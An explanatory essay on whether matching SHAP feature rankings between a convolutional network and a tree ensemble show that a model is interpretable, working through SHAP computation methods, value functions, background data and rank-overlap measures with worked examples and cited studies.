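# Does agreement between the feature rankings of a convolutional network and a tree ensemble show that a model's decisions are interpretable to humans?

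## The two kinds of model, feature rankings and the argument to be tested

A machine-learning model learns from examples to turn measurements, called features, into a prediction. Many of the most accurate models combine their features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the program. Researchers have therefore developed feature attribution methods, which assign each feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. One widely used method produces SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

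Researchers often use these numbers to compare models. They train two different kinds of model on the same task, for instance a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, rank each model's features by importance, and check how closely the rankings match. Some authors conclude from a close match that people can understand the network's decisions, but that inference takes several steps.

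### How a tree ensemble reaches an output

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single feature. A tree for predicting pump failures might first test whether vibration exceeds some threshold. Anyone can follow a tree like this by hand, going from each answer to the next test until the path ends at a leaf, which holds a number.

A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many such trees. In the gradient-boosted kind, training builds the trees one after another. Each new tree learns to predict the residuals, the gaps between the right answers and the current total, and so corrects the errors of the trees before it (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*). For a yes-or-no task, the total is usually on the log-odds scale, where zero means even chances and positive numbers favour "yes". If three trees contribute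 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, the total is 0.6, or about a 65% probability of "yes".

Real ensembles have far more than three trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes one trained on 79 features of 14,407 people to model their risk of death over twenty years. It has 6,765 trees, each up to four tests deep, so a single prediction can pass through some 27,000 tests. The paper calls a printout of the path through the trees unhelpful for ensembles of this size. A tree ensemble is a black box in the sense that a person can read each test but cannot put so many of them together.

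### How a convolutional network reaches an output

A CNN works on an ordered input, such as an image or a signal. It slides filters, which are small sets of learned weights, along the input. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. A large sum means this stretch of the input resembles the filter's pattern. The sums then pass through a non-linear function and become the input to another layer of filters, so later layers respond to combinations of patterns over wider stretches. In images, as Lin and Fukuyama note, this lets the network detect curves and edges where a simpler model would have only separate pixels. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error.

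The tutorial *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025) trains a small CNN to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone sensor data. The input is a window of 64 successive time steps, each with more than 500 named measurements. The first layer has 32 filters, each three steps wide, which move two steps at a time and so produce responses at 32 positions. A second layer of 16 filters reduces these to 16 positions, giving 256 numbers. The final layer combines these in weighted sums to give each activity a score. The network classified 91% of the test cases correctly.

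This network is tiny, but its first layer alone has more than 50,000 weights, and no single weight corresponds to a concept an engineer could name. *An Explainable Deep-Learning Approach to Detect Pediatric Sleep Apnea From Single-Channel Airflow* (2025) attributes the opacity of CNNs to their complexity and number of parameters, which is the usual explanation.

A CNN can also run along the columns of an ordinary table, which makes a feature-by-feature comparison with a tree ensemble possible. Bin Sawad and Binsawad (2026), in *Radiomics-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning for MRI-Based Prediction of Glioma Grade*, applied a CNN this way to numerical descriptions of brain tumours taken from scans. They grouped the columns by intensity, shape and texture to put related features next to each other, because the columns of a table have no natural order.

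Authors disagree about whether to class tree ensembles with neural networks as hard to interpret. Lundberg and Lee argue that a simple model can serve as its own explanation, but that an ensemble or a deep network is too hard to understand for that. *XAI and Android Malware Models* (2024) instead treats classic machine-learning techniques as relatively interpretable and most neural networks as opaque. Basu likewise calls boosted trees interpretable in general, through their nodes and splits, but adds that a method such as SHAP becomes more valuable as the model grows. In a study of laying hens' behaviour, *Feature engineering, parameter optimization, and interpretable modeling for accelerometer-based behavior recognition* (2026), the researchers had deep models that performed competitively but chose to explain the tree model because they considered its explanations more reliable.

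### From single predictions to a ranking

For each prediction, SHAP assigns every feature a value, and these values sum to the model's output minus its average output. SHAP divides this difference according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lin and Fukuyama give the example of a person whom a model predicts to earn less than $50,000 a year, with an output of −6.75 in log-odds. The person's lack of capital gains has by far the largest negative SHAP value.

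To turn SHAP values for single cases into a global ranking, researchers average each feature's absolute values over many cases and sort the features by the result. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) does this over all the held-out test samples, which is a common choice. Suppose a water company wants to predict which of its pumps will fail within a month, and the SHAP values of vibration for three pumps are +0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. Their plain average is only 0.2, because low vibration reduced the second pump's predicted risk, and that negative value cancels part of the other two. The average of the absolute values is 0.6, which better reflects how much vibration moved the output.

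Now suppose the company trains both kinds of model on the same five features and repeats the calculation over all its pumps.

| Feature | Tree ensemble: mean absolute SHAP value | Rank | CNN: mean absolute SHAP value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.60 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Bearing temperature | 0.41 | 2 | 0.29 | 3 |
| Hours since service | 0.25 | 3 | 0.37 | 2 |
| Flow rate | 0.09 | 4 | 0.06 | 5 |
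| Outlet pressure | 0.05 | 5 | 0.11 | 4 |

The ranking in such a table doesn't show whether high vibration raises or lowers the predicted risk, and it combines how strongly a feature acts with how often it acts. Lundberg and colleagues found medical measurements in their mortality model that had little importance on average but mattered enormously for particular people. For a CNN on a signal, every feature has a separate SHAP value at every time step, so ranking the features also requires reducing these values to one per feature. Basu kept only the values at the last step.

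The two lists share the same top three features, in slightly different order. The researcher would probably argue that the CNN's decisions are interpretable because two very different models both rely mainly on vibration, bearing temperature and time since service, and any maintenance engineer would have named those three.

Published papers make much the same argument. Bin Sawad and Binsawad compared the twenty features with the highest SHAP values across several families of model. They report an overlap of 82% for their best model, a CNN joined to a recurrent network (a type designed for sequences), and infer that it has "high interpretive fidelity". It is not entirely clear what the 82% measures, because they introduce the figures as overlap between model families but then describe this one as overlap with features that clinicians can interpret. *Advanced deep learning and transfer learning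 approaches for breast cancer classification* (2025) compares a random forest (a tree ensemble whose trees are trained independently), a boosted ensemble, a plain deep network and a CNN. It reports that the average radius and perimeter of the cell nuclei score highly in all four, and concludes that all the models, the CNN especially, offer "clinically useful interpretability". However, it acknowledges in its limitations section that the complexity of deep models can still hinder full transparency.

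### The argument in five premises

Neither paper sets its reasoning out step by step. Written in full, the inference needs something like this:

1. The two rankings measure the same quantity.
2. Their overlap exceeds what chance and shared data would produce.
3. The rankings report what each model relies on.
4. Models that rely on the same features decide in the same way.
5. A decision that rests on those features can be understood by people, because the features are familiar or because the tree model is already understood.

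Therefore, the CNN's decisions are interpretable to humans.

"Interpretable to humans" means here that a person can understand the decisions well enough to predict them or to find their errors.

The argument starts from two lists of feature names and ends with a claim about people. Premises 1 and 2 concern only whether the lists are comparable and whether their match needs a special explanation. Premise 3 connects the lists to the models. Premise 4 moves from which features a model uses to what it does with them, and premise 5 connects that to people.

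Premise 5 contains two different reasons why the decisions might be understandable, and the tree ensemble has a different role in each. The first is that the features are familiar. In that case the tree ensemble only serves as a check on which features matter, and in principle any other model could do the same. The second is that people already understand the tree ensemble, and the comparison is supposed to extend that understanding to the CNN. This works only if people do understand the tree ensemble. The breast cancer study relies on the first reason, since it stresses that tumour size is what clinicians would expect to matter. The view that classic models are the readable ones, as in *XAI and Android Malware Models*, supports the second.

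### Why the argument is attractive

The argument is appealing because the two kinds of model work so differently. A tree ensemble splits the data at thresholds, one feature at a time, and is built by adding trees. A CNN takes weighted sums over neighbouring inputs and learns by adjusting thousands of weights at once. If the CNN's ranking were a quirk of how CNNs learn, there would be no obvious reason for a model without filters or layers to share it. The two models seem unlikely to make the same mistakes, so it is natural to attribute their agreement to something outside both of them.

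This is presumably why some researchers compare several kinds of model. *Explainable machine learning with wavelet-enhanced multi-scale texture analysis* (2026), a study of heel ultrasound in diabetes, trained seven kinds of classifier and counted how often each feature appeared among the top five, to see whether the same features recurred "across different classification mechanisms". There is also some evidence that models built in similar ways rank features similarly. *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* (2026) compared the SHAP rankings of two boosted ensembles and a random forest, using a rank correlation on which 1 means identical order. The two boosted models correlated at 0.86 with each other, and at 0.82 and 0.67 with the forest. If similar construction accounts for part of the agreement between models, then agreement between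 dissimilar models looks like better evidence than agreement between similar ones.

The comparison is also easy to run. It takes two trained models and a few lines of code, and researchers don't have to test whether doctors or engineers understand the model's decisions.

### Weaker conclusions that authors sometimes intend

Some researchers report matching rankings without claiming that people can understand the model. They draw various more modest conclusions, and it would be unfair to hold them to the full argument.

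One possible conclusion from agreement is that the shared features carry signal, meaning that they contain real information about the thing to be predicted. *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction* (2026) compared two boosted models of heart disease to see whether they had found "similar sources of predictive information". Four of the five highest-ranked features were the same, and the full rankings correlated at 0.978. The study warns against reading the scores as evidence of causes. Its claim about the data, that these measurements help to predict the disease, could be true even if both models were entirely opaque.

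Another modest conclusion is that the ranking is stable, meaning that it would hold if a different model were used. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* (2026) ranks the features of a neural network by SHAP, then checks the top features against the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The same three blood measurements rank highest in both. The stated purpose of the check is to verify that the SHAP findings are robust, which is a claim about the ranking. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* merges the rankings of three models into a consensus ranking for a related purpose.

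Finally, an author may only want reassurance that the network is not using something strange, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of a scan. *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Microphysical Properties of Ice Crystals* (2025) reports that area ratio, circularity and contour area were the top three features for one of the properties its neural network predicts, and says that SHAP at the very least allows a qualitative check that the important features "match intuition". That check compares the features with a scientist's expectations, but a tree ensemble's ranking can be used for the comparison instead. A network that passes has shown no sign of using something strange, but this does not mean that anyone could predict its output for the next crystal.

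## How SHAP scores are computed for each kind of model

The first premise is that the CNN's ranking and the tree ensemble's ranking measure the same quantity. This needs checking even though researchers label both "SHAP", because the label covers several different calculations, and researchers often use one for trees and another for neural networks.

### The Shapley formula

Every SHAP method starts from the formula for the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953:

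$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i for one prediction, N is the set of all features, and M is the number of features in N. S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v gives the model's output when only some features are known, so the difference on the right is the change in output when feature i becomes known after the features in S.

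The fraction is a weight. If the features become known one at a time in a random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods. A feature's score is therefore the average change it makes over all possible orders.

Two features can be ordered in only two ways, so the calculation is easy to do by hand. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a small tree that predicts disease risk. The tree outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. A quarter of the patients have both symptoms, a quarter have only fever, a quarter have only cough, and a quarter have neither, so the average output is 20.

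Take a patient with both symptoms:

- With nothing known, v is the average output, 20.
- With only the fever known, v is 40, because half of the patients with a fever also cough. With only the cough known, v is 40 for the same reason.
- With both known, v is 80.

The fever raises the output by 20 (from 20 to 40) if it becomes known first, and by 40 (from 40 to 80) if it becomes known second. Its score is the average of these two increases, 30. The cough's score is also 30, and the two scores add up to 60, the gap between this patient's output and the average output.

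Software for tree ensembles also reports older scores that do not follow this formula. One is gain, the total reduction in error from all splits on a feature. In a second tree from the same paper, a cough adds ten points to the output even without a fever. Cough therefore has the larger effect and the larger mean absolute SHAP value, but fever ranks first by gain. Premise 1 fails if a researcher compares a gain ranking for the trees with a SHAP ranking for the CNN.

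### Filling in the unknown features

The formula requires an output for every group of known features, but a trained model such as a CNN can't run with a feature like bearing temperature left blank. The researcher therefore has to choose a value function to supply these outputs, and two are common.

The interventional value function, which many papers call marginal, keeps the known features fixed, fills in the unknown ones from a set of background data, and averages the model's outputs. It is the average of f(x_S, X_rest) over the background data, where f is the model, x_S the known values, and X_rest the filled-in ones. The conditional value function averages the outputs only over cases that match the known features, so it is the average of f(X) given that X_S equals x_S.

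Suppose we know only that a pump vibrates strongly. The interventional version combines the strong vibration with temperatures from other pumps, including cool ones that barely vibrate. The conditional version uses only temperatures from strongly vibrating pumps. The two versions give the same scores if the features are independent of each other, but real features seldom are.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain that the conditional version is hard to estimate and spreads credit among correlated features even if the model does not use all of them. The interventional version avoids both problems, but it runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. There are also formal objections to using either version as a measure of importance.

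The conditional and interventional versions share a name because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, then suggested assuming independent features to make the calculation practical. Under that assumption, the conditional version becomes the interventional one.

A small example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a dataset has two features, x1 and x2, which are always equal and have a mean of zero. Model A outputs x1 and Model B outputs x2, and each ignores the other feature. In a given case, both features equal x.

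Under the interventional version, model A outputs x when x1 is known. When only x2 is known, it outputs 0, because the filled-in values of x1 average to zero. Adding x1 therefore changes the output by x whether it comes before or after x2, so x1 scores x and x2 scores 0. In model B the scores are reversed.

Under the conditional version, knowing x2 in model A also gives an output of x, because every case with that value of x2 has the same value of x1. Whichever feature becomes known first adds x, and the second adds nothing. Each feature therefore receives x/2, as it does in model B by the same reasoning.

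| Model | Interventional score of x1 | Interventional score of x2 | Conditional score of x1 | Conditional score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (outputs x1) | x | 0 | x/2 | x/2 |
| B (outputs x2) | 0 | x | x/2 | x/2 |

For the same two models and the same data, the interventional scores disagree completely and the conditional scores agree completely. Both results are correct, because the models use different columns, which matters if one sensor fails, but give the same output whenever the columns match. Someone who reports only that "the SHAP rankings agree" leaves out which of these facts the agreement reflects.

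### TreeSHAP, the method for tree ensembles

The formula sums over every group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for a direct calculation at about 20 features. TreeSHAP, which comes in two versions, avoids this limit by using the structure of the trees.

The path-dependent version needs no background data, because it uses counts that the training software stored at each split. For a given group of known features, it works like this:

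1. Start at the top of the tree.
2. At a split on a known feature, follow the branch that the case belongs to.
3. At a split on an unknown feature, follow both branches, and weight each by the share of training cases at that split that went down it.
4. At each leaf reached, multiply the leaf's number by the accumulated weight, then add up the results.

Doing this for every group separately would still take too long. Lundberg and colleagues found a way to track all the groups in a single pass down the tree. An ensemble's scores are the sums of its trees' scores. With 1,000 trees, each ten tests deep, and 100 features, the researchers' program computed the scores for a prediction in 0.08 seconds.

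The result is exact for the four-step rule above, but the rule only approximates the conditional value function. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the error to step 3, which implicitly treats the feature at a split as independent of the features that remain. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) makes the related point that these scores come from a game that depends on the particular trained ensemble.

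In the duplicated-column example, x1 and x2 offer equally good splits, so an ensemble may use x1 every time. Path-dependent TreeSHAP then gives x2 a score of zero, although its true conditional score is half the total. In the formulas in *QuadraSHAP* (2026), a feature that no split on a path tests contributes a factor of one to that path, so making it known changes nothing. A feature that no tree splits on therefore always scores zero, however closely it tracks one that the trees use.

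The interventional version of TreeSHAP compares the case being explained with each case in a background set. For each pair, it goes down the tree and finds every leaf that some mixture of the two cases could reach. It adds to the scores of features that a leaf requires from the explained case and subtracts from the scores of those it requires from the background case. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows that summing these amounts over all the paths from root to leaf gives the Shapley values for that pair. The algorithm then averages these values over the background cases. The result is exact for the chosen background and depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. By 2023 this version was the default in the SHAP software.

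The fever and cough tree can show how much the versions may differ. This time the symptoms tend to occur together. Of 100 patients, 35 have both, 15 have only a fever, 5 have only a cough and 45 have neither. The tree tests fever first and then cough. It again outputs 80 for patients with both and 0 for the rest, so its average output is 28.

Suppose a patient has both symptoms, but only the fever is known. The path-dependent version follows the fever branch, where 35 of 50 patients cough, and gives 56. The interventional version draws the cough value from all 100 patients, of whom 40 cough, and gives 32. The table shows the rest of the calculation and the mean absolute scores over all 100 patients, which determine the global ranking.

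| Value function | Output with only fever known | Output with only cough known | Fever's score | Cough's score | Fever's mean absolute score | Cough's mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 56 | 40 | 34 | 18 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Interventional | 32 | 40 | 22 | 30 | 16.0 | 21.6 |
| Conditional | 56 | 70 | 19 | 33 | 17.5 | 25.2 |

The path-dependent version ranks fever first, while the other two rank cough first, even though the model and the patients are the same.

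The pairwise comparisons also give the interventional scores. Fever and cough each get 40 points when the background patient has neither symptom. Cough gets all 80 when the background patient has only a fever, and fever gets all 80 when the background patient has only a cough. Both get 0 when the background patient has both symptoms. Averaging over the 100 patients gives fever a score of 0.45 × 40 + 0.05 × 80 = 22 and cough a score of 0.45 × 40 + 0.15 × 80 = 30.

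The path-dependent scores also change with the order of the tests. A tree that tested cough before fever could give each patient the same output as one that tested fever first, but its path-dependent scores for the patient with both symptoms would be 7 for fever and 45 for cough. The interventional scores would still be 22 and 30.

### KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, the methods for CNNs

A CNN has no splits or leaves, so TreeSHAP does not apply to it. Researchers use one of three other methods, which Lundberg and Lee introduced or inspired.

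KernelSHAP treats the model as a black box. It switches off random groups of features by replacing their values with values from the background data, and records the output each time. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which features were on, and the coefficients are the SHAP scores. The Shapley kernel, the formula for the weights, gives the most weight to samples with very few or very many features on. With five features, a sample with one feature on gets a weight of 0.2 and a sample with two on gets about 0.07.

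If KernelSHAP could evaluate every group of inputs, its regression would return the exact Shapley values (by default, the interventional version). In practice it evaluates only a sample of groups, so its scores contain random error. Even the small activity-recognition CNN in the SHAP tutorial has over 32,000 inputs, so any feasible sample covers only a tiny fraction of the possible groups. This is one reason researchers often merge inputs before running the method.

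DeepSHAP is much faster because it uses the network's internal values. It runs the CNN once on the case being explained and once on a background case, and records the value of every unit in both runs. For each unit, it divides the change in output between the two runs by the change in input to get a multiplier. It then combines these multipliers from the last layer back to the first, as in the chain rule. An input's score is its overall multiplier times the difference between its values in the two runs.

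The original DeepSHAP compared each case with a single reference, the average input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proved that an interventional score is the average of the scores computed against each background case. Using the average input as the only reference gives the same score for a linear model but not in general. They therefore changed DeepSHAP to average the scores over many background cases.

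The multipliers still give only approximate Shapley values. For example, a single unit might compute 2·x1 + x2 − 1 and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Both inputs are 1 in the explained case and 0 in the background case. The sum inside the unit then goes from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. DeepSHAP gives x1 a score of 1.33 and x2 a score of 0.67. The Shapley formula gives 1.5 and 0.5, because x1 alone produces an output of 1 and x2 alone produces an output of 0.

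Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for networks built from linear layers and units of this type, given one background case, but the calculation above is a counterexample. The proof in the 2021 paper covers only models in which every step is linear, which excludes any useful CNN.

GradientSHAP uses gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. It picks a random background case and a random point on the straight line between that case and the case being explained. It calculates the gradient at that point and multiplies it by the difference between the two cases. The score is the average of this product over many random draws.

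More draws reduce the random error, but the scores generally do not converge to the ordinary Shapley values. For one background case, the average along the line is Integrated Gradients, which Sarpong and Commey identify with the Aumann–Shapley value. That value is related to the Shapley value but applies to quantities that change continuously. For example, suppose a model outputs x1² × x2 and both inputs go from 0 to 1. Neither input has any effect alone, so the Shapley formula gives each a half, while the gradient method gives 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2.

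| Method | Works on | Value function | Exact or approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Trees | Built from training counts at each split | Exact for its own rule, approximate for the conditional version |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Trees | Interventional | Exact for the chosen background data |
| KernelSHAP | Any model | Interventional by default | Exact with every group of features, otherwise a sampled estimate |
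| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | Interventional | Exact for linear models, otherwise approximate |
| GradientSHAP | Models with usable gradients | Continuous changes from background cases | A sampled estimate of a related quantity |

GradientSHAP is not useful for a tree ensemble because the ensemble's output is constant except for jumps at the thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. KernelSHAP is the only method in the table that works directly on both kinds of model. Using interventional TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the CNN is also reasonable, since both methods are designed to compute the same quantity. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is a poor match for DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP.

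### Settings that must match

Even with the right pair of methods, two rankings are comparable only if they use the same output scale, background data, value function and feature definitions. These requirements correspond to the first four items in a ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose for studies that report attributions. The output scale, background data and feature definitions are easier to overlook than the value function.

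The output scale matters because the same change in log-odds can produce a large or small change in probability, depending on the starting value. Suppose one feature raises the log-odds from 4 to 6 in nearly certain cases, and another raises them from 0 to 1 in evenly balanced cases. The first feature has twice the effect in log-odds, but it raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points, while the second raises it by 23. Explanations of boosted trees often use log-odds, and many CNNs end in a step that turns scores into probabilities, so a researcher who accepts the defaults can easily end up with one ranking on each scale.

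SHAP compares each case with background data, so the scores depend on which data is chosen. Chen and colleagues explained a neural network's prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of death within fifteen years. His age and sex had a large effect when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men instead, his sex had no effect, his age had a smaller one, and physical activity became much more important. Both explanations are correct, but their feature rankings are not comparable.

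The same paper shows that a poorly chosen background can bias the SHAP scores for a CNN. With a single all-black image as the background, the black parts of an object receive almost no credit, because they do not differ from the background. This bias appeared in the explanations for pictures of a plane, a horse and an ostrich, each with black areas. With 1,000 random training images as the background, the dark pixels received a large share of the credit.

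For CNNs, the hardest part is defining the features. A tree ensemble might receive one number for the average vibration over a minute, while the CNN receives the raw signal. The researcher then has to merge the CNN's scores for the separate time steps into one score, which depends on the method used. If three steps have scores of +0.5, −0.4 and +0.1, their sum is 0.2 and the sum of their absolute values is 1.0. Keeping only the last step, as the SHAP tutorial does, gives 0.1.

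Another option is to treat all the vibration inputs as one feature from the start and switch them on and off together. The result can differ from the sum of their separate scores. Suppose a model multiplies two vibration readings and one temperature reading, all of which go from 0 to 1. If we score the readings separately, each gets a third, so vibration gets two thirds in total, but it gets only a half if we score it as one feature. The same problem arises with pixels, which researchers often merge into patches called superpixels.

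Two models can receive different inputs even when they are trained on the same table of data. In the mortality study by Lundberg and colleagues, the boosted trees received the original measurements with missing values left blank, while the neural network received the same table with the blanks filled in by averages. Only the trees could use the fact that a value was missing, so a feature that was often missing carried slightly different information in each model's input.

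### A stroke study that changed the method along with the model

*Explainable machine learning for stroke risk prediction* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares several models trained on 10,000 health records. It explains the tree ensembles with TreeExplainer, the software for TreeSHAP. It explains a neural network with KernelExplainer, the software for KernelSHAP, using 100 random training cases as the background. The network is a multi-layer perceptron, which has no convolutional filters, but the same choice of explainer and background arises for a CNN.

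The feature rankings differed between models. In CatBoost, a boosted tree model, the top five features were age, high blood pressure, average glucose, heart disease and body mass index. The neural network gave more weight to smoking and socioeconomic status, and XGBoost, another boosted model, gave more weight to type of work and place of residence. The researchers attribute the differences to how well each model captures interactions between variables.

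They may be right, but the explanation method changed along with the model, so their design cannot separate the effects of the two. The paper's methods section also omits the output scale and the version of TreeSHAP. Age had a correlation of about 0.5 with both high blood pressure and heart disease, so the choice of value function could easily have shifted credit among the three. But the two boosted models differed from each other even though both were explained with TreeExplainer, so the explanation method probably does not account for all the differences. Running KernelExplainer on the tree models with the same 100 background cases would have helped to show how much the method contributed.

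### Why methods disagree about a single model

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early attempt to measure how much the attribution method can affect feature rankings when the model stays fixed. The researchers applied six methods, including KernelSHAP and four based on gradients, to models trained on four datasets. For each prediction, they compared the methods' rankings using several measures of overlap.

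Agreement between the methods varied widely. On a CNN that recognises objects in photographs, the rankings from KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, had a correlation of 0.90 on superpixels. Those from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels. On a text model, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top eleven words. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements in their own work.

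These figures are for single predictions, and averaging over many cases could reduce some of the differences. They are still a reason for caution about premise 1. If two methods can produce unrelated rankings of the same pixels in the same CNN, a mismatch between the rankings of a CNN and a tree ensemble is not evidence about the models until someone has ruled out the methods as the cause.

In later work, Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities, in which case "it would be strange if they agreed". They give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, where two different sets of scores are each correct for the background used. With a background of (0, 0), each input gets a score of 1/2. With (1, 0), the second input gets 1 and the first gets 0, because only the second differs from its background value.

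Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) test a similar idea in *GRANITE*. They trace disagreement between methods to how each method divides the effects of interacting features among them and how it handles features that depend on each other. Their program uses simple splits, like those in a decision tree, to divide the data into regions where these interactions and dependencies are weak. If their diagnosis is correct, methods that disagree over the whole dataset should agree within the regions.

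They tried this on hourly bicycle rentals in 2011 and 2012, with boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network. For the boosted trees, one important split separated working days from other days. The hour of the day affects rentals very differently on each, with rush-hour peaks on working days and an afternoon peak on other days. With regions defined by up to three successive splits, 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the model and the pair of methods.

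This is good evidence that the two sources matter, but the test is narrow. The researchers define disagreement as a difference caused by one of these two sources, so they could not have found a third. They also compared explanations of only one model at a time, on a table with ten features. A CNN whose input has thousands of correlated pixels would probably need far more regions than anyone could read.

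A comparison between a CNN and a tree ensemble should first remove differences in method. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that the output and features match, then that the value function and background data match, and then measuring the approximation error against a more thorough calculation. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after all three checks. The same checks should apply to agreement, since mismatched settings can also hide a real difference between the models.

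The third check is unusually easy with the tree ensemble because interventional TreeSHAP computes the ensemble's SHAP scores exactly. A researcher can run KernelSHAP on the same ensemble, with the same background data and number of samples as for the CNN, and compare its estimates with the exact scores. If KernelSHAP cannot reproduce the ensemble's exact feature ranking, there is little reason to trust the ranking it gives for the CNN.

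## How overlap between two rankings is measured

If the explanation methods and their settings match, the second premise requires the two rankings to overlap more than they would from chance and shared data alone. The effect of chance is easier to check because it can be calculated, but the result depends on how overlap is measured and what counts as a random ranking.

### The common measures

The simplest measure is top-k overlap, the number of features that appear among the k highest in both rankings. Authors often report it as a share of k. The Jaccard index instead divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list:

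$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{r}{2k-r}$$

Overlap is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k. The Jaccard index divides the same number by the count of distinct features across both lists. If two top-five lists share four features, the overlap is 80% but the Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67.

In the pump example, the tree ensemble's order was vibration, bearing temperature, hours since service, flow rate, outlet pressure. The CNN's order was vibration, hours, temperature, pressure, flow rate. Both lists have the same top three features in a different order, so the overlap at k = 3 is 100% and the Jaccard index is 1. At k = 2 they share only vibration, so the overlap is 50% and the Jaccard index is 0.33. At k = 4 the figures are 75% and 0.6. A researcher who picks k after seeing the rankings can report any of these.

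Both measures ignore the order within the top k. Spearman's correlation uses the order of all the features:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \Delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Here d is the number of features and Δᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. Vibration has the same rank in both pump lists and every other feature moves by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

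Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of features. If the rankings put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Two of the ten pairs appear in opposite order in the two pump lists, so τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Both correlations run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and average zero for random ones.

Suppose the water company trains two more CNNs. The second CNN ranks the ensemble's top three features in reverse order, and the third only swaps the ensemble's third and fourth features.

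| Comparison with the tree ensemble | Top-3 overlap | Jaccard index at k = 3 | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First CNN | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second CNN (top three reversed) | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third CNN (third and fourth swapped) | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The third CNN is the worst match by top-3 overlap and the best by either correlation.

The correlations treat a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) rejects Kendall's correlation partly for this reason, since its authors only wanted to use the highest-ranked items. They chose rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed for lists such as search results:

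$$RBO=(1-p)\sum_{j\ge 1}p^{\,j-1}A_j$$

Aⱼ is the share of the top j features that the two lists have in common. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights shrink down the list. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) calls p the persistence.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, used this measure to compare SHAP rankings with those of an alternative method, on models that included boosted trees and a CNN. They set p to 0.5 and stopped at depth 5 because people can take in only a few features. The first three depths then have 87.5% of the weight. The weights for all five depths add up to 0.97, so identical lists score 0.97 unless the researcher rescales the result.

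All of these measures can be misleading when features have almost equal scores, because a tiny error then determines their order. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared two approximations of the same Shapley values. The two rankings usually matched for the highest-ranked columns of a database but often differed further down, where a difference in rank may mean very little.

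### When the measures disagree in practice

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models, including three neural networks and two tree ensembles, on the same 47 features to predict whether medical shipments would go by air or by surface. The Spearman correlations between the models' SHAP rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, but the average Jaccard index for their top five features was only 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five. One pair of models shared just one. Balfaqih and Arief explain that the correlations are high because all the models assign little importance to most of the features.

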